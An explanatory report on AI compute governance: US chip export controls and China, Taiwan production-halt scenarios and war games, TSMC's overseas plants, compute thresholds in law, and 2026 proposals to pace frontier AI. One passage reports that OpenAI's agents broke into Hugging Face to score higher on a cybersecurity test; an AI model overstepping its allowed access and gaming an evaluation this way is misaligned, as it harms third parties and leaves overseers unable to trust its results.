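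Beijing has imposed its own limits. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA about the security of the H20 and told large companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 too (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). NVIDIA's low sales in China therefore reflect decisions by both governments.

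### A preserved lead or faster self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the controls point out that China's companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, even though the country has plenty of electricity, engineers and money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In *Protecting the Foundation*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Congress that controls on chips and equipment were critical to American leadership in AI. Compute affects how well a country's best model scores on benchmarks, and also how many experiments the country can run, how many users it can serve and how many AI agents it can operate.

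Critics reply that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to leave NVIDIA's chips and its CUDA software. Now each company that rewrites its code for Huawei's Ascend chips makes it easier for the next company to switch. Huang said in October 2025 that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls had made limited progress towards their goals but had clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. If that drive succeeds, the United States will have lost the Chinese market and its leverage over China's chip supply.

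Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and CSIS itself calls the drive long-standing. They add that Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington allowed them, so looser licensing might not have saved NVIDIA's position. Critics can fairly respond that Washington changed its H20 policy twice within four months in 2025, which would make any buyer hesitate to depend on a US supplier.

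The controls have probably both preserved an American lead and pushed China towards self-sufficiency. The chip shortage affects Chinese developers now, while a complete domestic supply chain would take years longer. So far the evidence for a preserved lead in compute is stronger than the evidence for self-sufficiency, because Huawei's planned output is still tiny compared with American purchases, and some of its past output depended on TSMC and Samsung. The evidence that the controls preserved a lead in models is weaker, because the gap is a matter of months and distillation and rented chips may have narrowed it.

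The controls also have a much better record on EUV lithography machines than on AI chips. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, and China is not known to have obtained one. Each is the size of a bus and depends on the company's engineers for maintenance. NVIDIA sells millions of accelerators, often through server makers and distributors, and even its chief executive accepts that some reach China illegally.

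## Scenario studies of a halt in Taiwan's chip production

TSMC makes nearly all frontier AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims and which lies in an earthquake zone. Halting its plants there would cut the chip supply far more than any export control has. There has never been a long halt, so estimates of the damage come from economic models and war games.

### How long the supply would stop

Chips already in data centres would keep working, and new ones would keep arriving for a while. Epoch AI puts the delay from packaging to shipping at about eight weeks, and from sale to use at three months. On those figures, chips that had left Taiwan before the halt could add capacity for up to five months. Deliveries would probably slow sooner, because companies also assemble some of the servers in Taiwan.

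If TSMC had to restart with fresh wafers, the first accelerators would ship at least 16 weeks after the plants reopened. A 20-week halt would then leave a gap of about 28 weeks in shipments (20 plus 16, minus the 8 weeks' worth already on their way). Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks under a full blockade, and thinks idle plants could take months to resume exports.

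Replacing destroyed plants would take years. In 2020 TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, as the site for a factory, which reached volume production in late 2024. Builders finished the shell of its second Phoenix plant in 2025, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the target for volume production. TSMC first has to install the machines and get usable chips from them consistently. Other plants have little spare capacity to make up for a loss, since advanced chips are already in short supply.

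### The cost of a war or a blockade

Bloomberg Economics modelled five futures for Taiwan. These are its estimates of lost GDP in the first year for the three that involve more conflict:

| Scenario | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% |
| Full blockade | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Higher tension, no major crisis | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

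A war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. For simplicity, both the war and the blockade last a year in the model, although Bloomberg Economics expects a real blockade to end much sooner.

Based on factory capacity in 2024, losing Taiwan's production would remove 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. In the model, a chip is a "golden screw", a part without which nobody can finish the product, so a blockade that removes about 60% of advanced chips also removes 60% of smartphone production. The model uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate the resulting losses for suppliers such as metal producers. The war scenario adds port closures, a complete halt in US-China trade and a financial shock about as large as the one after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

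The result depends heavily on the golden-screw assumption. The loss would be smaller if manufacturers had large stocks or could redesign their products. If every chip-dependent industry stopped completely, a war would cost the world more than 15% of GDP. A confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association put the American loss from a cut-off at 11% of GDP, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*. That is two-thirds higher than Bloomberg's figure for the American loss in a war, but the study's assumptions are not public.

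Neither figure measures AI compute. The 62% also understates how much AI companies depend on Taiwan, because it counts advanced factories that make no accelerators for the big American designers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic at 92%, using a 2021 source. Bloomberg Economics warns that a crash in AI investment could push costs above its estimates. It considers higher tension the most likely of its five scenarios but gives no numerical probability for a war or a blockade, so readers cannot calculate an expected loss from its cost estimates.

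### War games of a blockade

*Lights Out?*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes 26 war games that CSIS ran of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 2028. Each game covered up to 20 weeks. Every week, the players chose their moves, and a model calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan and how much electricity the fuel they brought could produce.

Electricity turned out to be Taiwan's weakest point. The researchers first calculated what would happen if no ships got through. Natural gas would run out in about 10 days, The Strategist reports, and coal in week nine, leaving 20% of normal electricity production. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Mark Cancian says this is enough only for emergency services. Defense News (2025) adds that all manufacturing, including chip production, would stop at that level.

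In one game, American and Taiwanese convoys tried to get through while both sides limited the fighting. Electricity fell to 35% of normal but recovered fully within the 20 weeks, and more than 100 merchant ships were lost. TSMC normally uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity, so keeping it running at the low point would have taken almost a quarter of the supply. Taiwan's government would have to choose between chip plants and other users. Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery expect that an "energy quarantine" could force a choice between chipmakers and hospitals within weeks, according to Fox News.

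War games like these are useful for finding weak points and comparing remedies. In the no-ships calculation, for example, larger fuel stocks and other preparations kept electricity at 80% in week eight. But the results are weak evidence of how likely any outcome is, because the designers chose the scenarios and fixed the level of escalation in 19 of the games.

An invasion would probably be worse for the plants, even if it failed. In CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated a Chinese landing in most of 24 war games, but Taiwan's economy was devastated.

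### Earthquakes, power cuts and the war with Iran

TSMC has recovered quickly from short shocks. In April 2024, it had more than 70% of its chipmaking machines working again within ten hours of Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years. It estimated the loss at about NT$3 billion, less than half a percent of that quarter's revenue. Another earthquake, in January 2025, cost it about NT$5.3 billion. The energy newsletter Doomberg quotes a press report of three major power cuts in Taiwan in seven years, a period in which TSMC kept growing.

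Longer disruptions have done more damage. *Sovereignty in the digital era* (2025) says that storms in Texas and droughts in Taiwan worsened the last global chip shortage. The industry is also vulnerable to a local accident. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that most AI chips were made with TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, which probably only two or three plants could run.

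The war with Iran tested Taiwan's energy imports. From the end of February 2026, it mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) nevertheless predicted in April that chip production would continue. TSMC had spent only about 3% of its 2024 revenue on electricity, and chipmakers could outbid most other buyers of helium. TSMC later reported a record profit for the third quarter, which would have been unlikely during a serious shortage of electricity or helium.

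When the Gulf closed, Taiwan could buy gas elsewhere, and its government said a major producer had promised supplies. That is encouraging about price shocks but is weak evidence about a blockade, because money would not help if no tanker could reach the island.

### Plants in the United States, Japan and Germany

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. President Trump gave the figure as $365 billion at a ceremony on 4 December 2026, and TSMC corrected it the same week. The table combines GeekRadar's account, dates from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and the process TrendForce reports for the fourth plant.

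| Arizona plant | Process | Latest reported stage | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 (5-nanometre family) | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Equipment due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 | By 2030 |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | Site preparation in July 2026 | No date |
| Fifth | More advanced | Ground broken in December 2026 | No date |
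| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No date |

TSMC originally planned to start production at the second plant in 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, later listed the date as 2028, so the current target is earlier than the revised date but later than the original one. Once all the announced plants are complete, Arizona should have around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

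The Arizona plants still depend on Taiwan for people and technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they rely on about 2,000 Taiwanese engineers and staff, equal to more than half of TSMC's local workforce of about 3,500. Taiwan's parliament passed a law in 2025 that bars TSMC from taking its most advanced process abroad, according to *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* (Tom's Hardware).

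TSMC's plants elsewhere would help AI companies less. Its first Japanese plant, in Kumamoto, makes older types of chip, mainly for cars, cameras and industry, and the plant under construction in Dresden, Germany, will also make older types. A second Japanese plant is due to make 3-nanometre chips but has not opened yet.

The US government has used subsidies and tariffs to bring chip production to the United States. The Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for Arizona, while Trump threatened tariffs on imported chips. In a January 2026 agreement between the United States and Taiwan, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States. While a company is building a chip plant there, it can import chips equal to up to two and a half times the plant's planned capacity without paying chip tariffs. The exemption rewards companies for building new plants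 without cutting off the Taiwanese chips that American data centres need until those plants open.

According to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, officials also used secret briefings to warn executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm about Chinese plans to take Taiwan. Taiwan News reports that the industry largely resisted moving its orders. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) describes American self-sufficiency as unrealistic and recommends approving second suppliers in advance.

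### How many AI chips could be made without Taiwan

TSMC's first Arizona plant could already supply many processor dies in an emergency. Apple says the plant is making more than 100 million chips for the company in 2026. If each chip measures one square centimetre and 90% of them work, Apple needs about 14,500 wafers a month. At 22 accelerators per wafer, the same wafers could supply 3.8 million Blackwells a year. That is about 9.5 million H100e, or 30% of the roughly 32 million that companies were on course to buy in 2026. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that Apple gives up its entire supply, and some of Apple's chips are smaller and so need fewer wafers. The plant also can't make the 3-nanometre dies in NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips.

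Packaging sets a much lower limit. *Artificial Intelligence* estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced packaging. Some of its competitors are also in Taiwan. Intel and Amkor have plants elsewhere, but have not shown that they can package the largest accelerators in volume. A reasonable estimate is that under 5% of frontier AI chips could be made and packaged without Taiwan today.

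By 2028, plants outside Taiwan might have about 5 to 15% of packaging capacity. This range assumes they could package the equivalent of 15,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, on top of the 260,000 forecast for TSMC. It is a guess, because the plants have not opened. Amkor plans to start production at a new Arizona campus in early 2028, while TSMC has given no date for its own American packaging plant. Memory shortages could hold output below that share, because SK Hynix buys the base dies for its newest HBM from TSMC, and a war would disrupt shipping from South Korea.

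The stock of chips gives a rough estimate of how a halt would affect AI. At recent growth rates, companies will have bought the equivalent of about 52 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 135 million by the end of 2027. If Taiwan made no chips in 2027 and plants elsewhere supplied 5% of normal production, the total would reach only about 56 million, plus any chips in transit. That is about 40% of the compute expected by then. Developers could still train large models on the chips they had, but to make a training run much bigger, they would have to take capacity from users or experiments.

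*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than China's, because the West relies on Taiwanese chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 study that found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. The two claims are compatible, because the study measures exposure across the whole economy rather than in AI alone.

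Even in AI, the United States would start far ahead of China. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. If American plants could replace 4% of NVIDIA's normal output, they would match Huawei. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, adds that China would probably lose its imported and smuggled chips, so the American advantage might survive. A long halt would threaten that lead more, because China could keep expanding its own production while the United States waited for new plants.

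### Does dependence on TSMC deter an attack?

Microwave Journal describes the "silicon shield" as the theory that Taiwan's indispensable role in chip production deters Chinese military action. Bloomberg's figures support the theory, since China would lose a larger share of GDP than the United States in either a war or a blockade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use the AI industry's dependence on Taiwan to make the business case for stability, including to Beijing.

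The opposing argument is that such valuable plants are worth seizing. In 2022 Chen Wenling, a Chinese economist, called for China to take TSMC if the West imposed sanctions, according to Domino Theory. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which China holds live-fire exercises around the island in 2027 while Xi Jinping assures TSMC's customers that their shipments are safe. Beijing then gains influence over the plants without stopping production. China might also accept losing the plants if it believed that this would halt an American lead in AI.

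These arguments rest on different assumptions about Beijing's aims. Taiwan's chip industry deters an invasion if Chinese leaders care most about their own economic losses, but not if they care more about China's position relative to the United States. The industry might also have little effect if they would accept almost any loss to prevent Taiwan's independence, which Bloomberg Economics considers the most likely trigger for an invasion.

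The case for seizing TSMC also depends on China being able to keep the plants running. The plants would still need TSMC's engineers, ASML's maintenance and imported materials, and the US government might extend its export controls to the island. Seizing the plants therefore looks like a poor way to get advanced chips, though stopping production would be enough to deny them to the United States.

Moving production to Arizona would reduce what the United States stands to lose, and perhaps its reasons to defend Taiwan, but would not reduce China's losses by much. It is hard to test how much the shield matters today. At the CSIS launch, Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, complained that people credit deterrence whenever an attack doesn't happen, without studying why. The absence of a Chinese invasion since TSMC was founded in 1987 doesn't settle the question, because China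 did not invade Taiwan in the nearly four decades before that either.

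## Arguments for and against governing AI through compute

Very few factories make the chips used to train AI models, which exposes AI companies to a halt in production in Taiwan but also gives governments something to regulate. Anyone can copy the file that holds a finished model, but training one takes thousands of physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases a general case for regulation on this difference. Its 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, disagreed about which policies were desirable, so the paper mostly describes what governments could do.

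### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

The paper rates compute, the other inputs to AI and the trained model itself on four properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
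| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Something is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. Unlike a published algorithm, which any number of people can use at once, a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed because the idea was already public.

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties would give governments three abilities: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who can build advanced models. An international register could help if every AI chip had an identifier and sellers had to record each transfer. Allocation means steering chips towards some projects or countries, or slowing AI development as a whole. Enforcement means cutting off a developer that breaks the rules, much as a hosting company can shut down the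 server behind an illegal website.

Governments regulate most products at the point of sale or use, which the paper argues would be too late for the most dangerous models. A thief could run a stolen copy on a small amount of hardware, where nobody is likely to find it, and a model could do harm before its developer releases it. In an example of the second problem, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026 to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A law covering only released models would not have applied to that test.

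### How the four properties hold up in 2026

Supply is still concentrated in the parts of the chain that are hardest to copy. In 2024 the paper put NVIDIA's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%. Its share of AI compute is now nearer two-thirds if the total includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A regulator would therefore have to deal with several chip designers, but still only one main foundry and one maker of EUV machines.

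The largest data centres have become easier to detect. Sastry and colleagues wrote of data centres costing up to several billion dollars, while the Abilene site cost about $31 billion. They also acknowledged that finding a data centre would not show which models were inside it. Smaller sites are still easy to miss.

Excludability has the most mixed record. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, but Chinese buyers have still gained access to many chips by smuggling them in or renting them abroad. A cloud company can disconnect a customer within minutes, though it loses revenue by doing so. Cloud companies also often compete with their customers, so a government that relied on them to deny access would have to watch for abuse.

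Inspectors can easily count chips on site, but estimates made from outside can be wrong by a factor of about two. An error of that size could affect whether a law is applied to a model near its compute threshold, though it would hardly matter for a model ten times above it.

### Thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model. Its main attraction is that a developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but can test the model's abilities only later.

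The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless it succeeds, it has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its abilities or its number of users. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

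California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

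Crossing these thresholds is allowed but brings duties. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost a tenth as much. DeepSeek-V3 is below both thresholds, the largest Llama 3 model is above only the European one, and Grok 4 is above both.

Nobody has a complete count of the models above each compute threshold, since the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The first it found above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

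These projections count DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted each released version separately would count more models. Either way, a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary models over time. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and SB 53 requires a California agency to recommend updates every year.

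### Reporting duties and customer checks

Most AI developers rent chips, so a government that knows only who owns them will miss many of the users. Sastry and colleagues propose "know your customer" checks like those in banking. A cloud company would verify the identity of anyone renting a very large amount of compute and report the job to a regulator. Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses for billing.

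The United States came close to adopting such a system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, told companies to notify the government before a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, report their large clusters and share the results of safety tests. It also called for checks on foreign cloud customers. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for those checks in January 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order on his first day. California's legislature included customer checks in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The later SB 53 does not include them.

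The United States has since brought back checks on cloud computing through export law, with the November 2026 licensing rule for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The rule is meant to keep compute from a rival country, so it gives the government no information about what American developers are training.

Customer checks also miss some of the largest developers. Google and SpaceXAI train on their own chips, so there is no outside cloud company to report them, and a reporting system has to cover developers as well. A customer could also split a job among several cloud companies to keep each part small, and only a regulator that received all the reports would notice.

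The reports would be valuable to spies because they would show how far every leading developer had got. Sastry and colleagues warn that even an employee who left the regulator for a company could take useful secrets with them.

### Objections to counting training compute

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, that small models often outperform older large ones, and that governments have not justified the thresholds they chose. If governments use thresholds at all, she wants them to adjust the thresholds as new models are released and use them as one part of a broader index of risk.

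Later events have supported her. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself determine a developer's obligations. On that view, missing a dangerous model is more serious than catching a harmless one, which only creates some paperwork. Most of the other objections describe ways a threshold could miss dangerous models.

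**Falling compute requirements.** If algorithms become 1.9 to 3.5 times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two to three and a half years. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the same improvements help the largest developers go further, so they will usually discover a dangerous ability first. That gives governments some time to prepare before it spreads, but it helps only if they use that time, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen remains dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. Specialised models can also be dangerous with little compute, as Sastry and colleagues concede. Biden's order set a limit a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

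**Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.** SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so moving compute from pretraining to those stages does not avoid the law. But the total does not change when a user lets a finished model reason for ten times as long. A cloud company would notice someone running millions of long tasks, because that still takes a large stock of chips, but it would not notice one user running a few. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, suggests regulating companies instead of models, for example those that spend very large sums on AI research. This would also cover the experiments that take most of a developer's research compute. The revenue tests in the American state laws are a step towards this approach.

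Methods such as DiLoCo, which spread training over several sites, make a run harder to find, but they do not reduce the number of operations, so the developer's legal duties stay the same. Distributed training is therefore a stronger objection to a system that relies on satellite images than to one that relies on audited reports.

**Distillation.** A distilled model can be far more capable than its own training compute suggests. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Regulating the original developer may also help. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. But once a strong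 model is public, a compute threshold can do little about models distilled from it.

Together, these objections make a good case against using training compute as the only test of danger. They are much weaker against using it to decide which developers should report to a regulator, because the companies with the most chips are still the most likely to build the most capable models.

### Power over everyone else

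A regulator could reach most frontier development by dealing with a dozen companies, but regulation would also give each of them a competitive advantage. Cloud companies that check customers would learn more about their rivals' plans, and established developers can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new ones. Sastry and colleagues count the centralisation of power among the main risks of their proposal. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, limiting controls to dangers that justify preventive action, and reviewing the controls regularly.

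Competition law has done little about this concentration so far. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and at Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and found that none qualified for a merger investigation. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that such partnerships could restrict other companies' access to compute and make it harder for AI developers to change suppliers, but the report did not lead directly to any limits on them. Merger law is poorly suited to a developer that rents most of its chips from a competitor but remains a separate company.

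Breaking up the market would also hurt safety. More chip designers and cloud companies would lower prices and reduce dependence on any one of them, but there would be more places to inspect and the AI race would probably speed up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* both calls for limits on AI and credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. Competitors that agree to hold back their products also risk breaking antitrust law, which is one reason to involve governments in any slowdown.

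A system of compute governance that relied on chokepoints in the chip supply chain would give the United States, and to a lesser extent Taiwan and the Netherlands, power over people who cannot vote in those countries. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu found in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) that only about 30 countries hosted the accelerators used for advanced AI in the public cloud regions they examined. The rest have to use data centres abroad, under another country's laws. Even a country with its own data centre usually depends on American chip designs, and the US government can restrict further supplies, as it planned to do to most of the world under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

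Public compute programmes try to spread access. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives academics time on government and donated machines. India subsidises access to more than 38,000 GPUs at under a dollar an hour. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cluster, but building it depends on funding from the legislature.

These programmes are useful for research but are too small to compete with the leading developers. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of Europe's most powerful public AI machines when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 accelerators, each comparable to an H100. It has less than half a percent of the compute at Colossus 2, and a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take all of Isambard-AI's capacity for about a year and a half. The European Commission's planned "gigafactories" would come much closer to the leading developers' scale.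 Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, which would provide about a quarter of Abilene's compute if they were Blackwell GPUs.

### Treaty caps

Some researchers want governments to use compute to slow AI development, or "pace the frontier". In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to do this. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios.

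The strictest proposal is a treaty set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would have to register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could not easily break the ban on an unregistered cluster. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the 10²⁴ limit, so the treaty would forbid repeating training runs that companies completed in 2024, as well as training the next generation of models.

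Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development but opposes halting it. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, instead wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, and to resume, slowly, only if the talks fail.

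### Anthropic's delay and waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

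Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is so small largely because Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep improving methods during the delay, and the next run will benefit. The delay may still be worthwhile for the reason Anthropic gave, since better security could prevent a theft even if AI progress hardly slows.

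Amodei also proposes a 60- to 90-day waiting period before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The estimates below come from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
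|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | – |

A 60-day wait causes a delay of more than 60 days because it slows every round of improvement. But research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the total delay is still far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If six more generations of models separated today's AI from the danger point, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days.

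### Limiting the share of compute for research

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit compute directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, have auditors check the figures, and then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. They illustrate the idea with an invented company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
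|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguards that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The plan is commercially attractive because customers want more computing than companies can supply. How much it would slow research depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Under the standard formula for research effort, cutting compute from 64% to 15% while labour stayed the same would leave between 38% and 55% of the original effort. The figure could be lower because AI systems doing research would have to run on the same capped chips.

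A cap on compute for AI R&D would slow research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment would change the feedback loop over time. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as similar to or slightly better than waiting periods and would ideally combine the two. Both need auditors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any rule on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Anthropic has begun to publish its own compute allocation and promises, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to let outside evaluators verify such figures.

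### OpenAI's perplexity limits

OpenAI wants to limit ability rather than chips. Its article of 30 November, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower perplexity means better prediction. At the pace METR measured for OpenAI's models since February 2026, perplexity on the company's test would fall by about 14% a year. Under Jakub Pachocki's plan, each company would commit not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

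Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity also reflects better algorithms. Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls it much better than compute alone for this reason. Anthropic's Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the saved compute into reinforcement learning, which the measure does not cover. Perplexity limits would need to be combined with other tests, which Pachocki's plan allows for. Downes (2026) is more dismissive in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

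### Who would set the pace?

All these measures are voluntary so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that pacing should be predictable and verifiable across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block dangerous training and releases.

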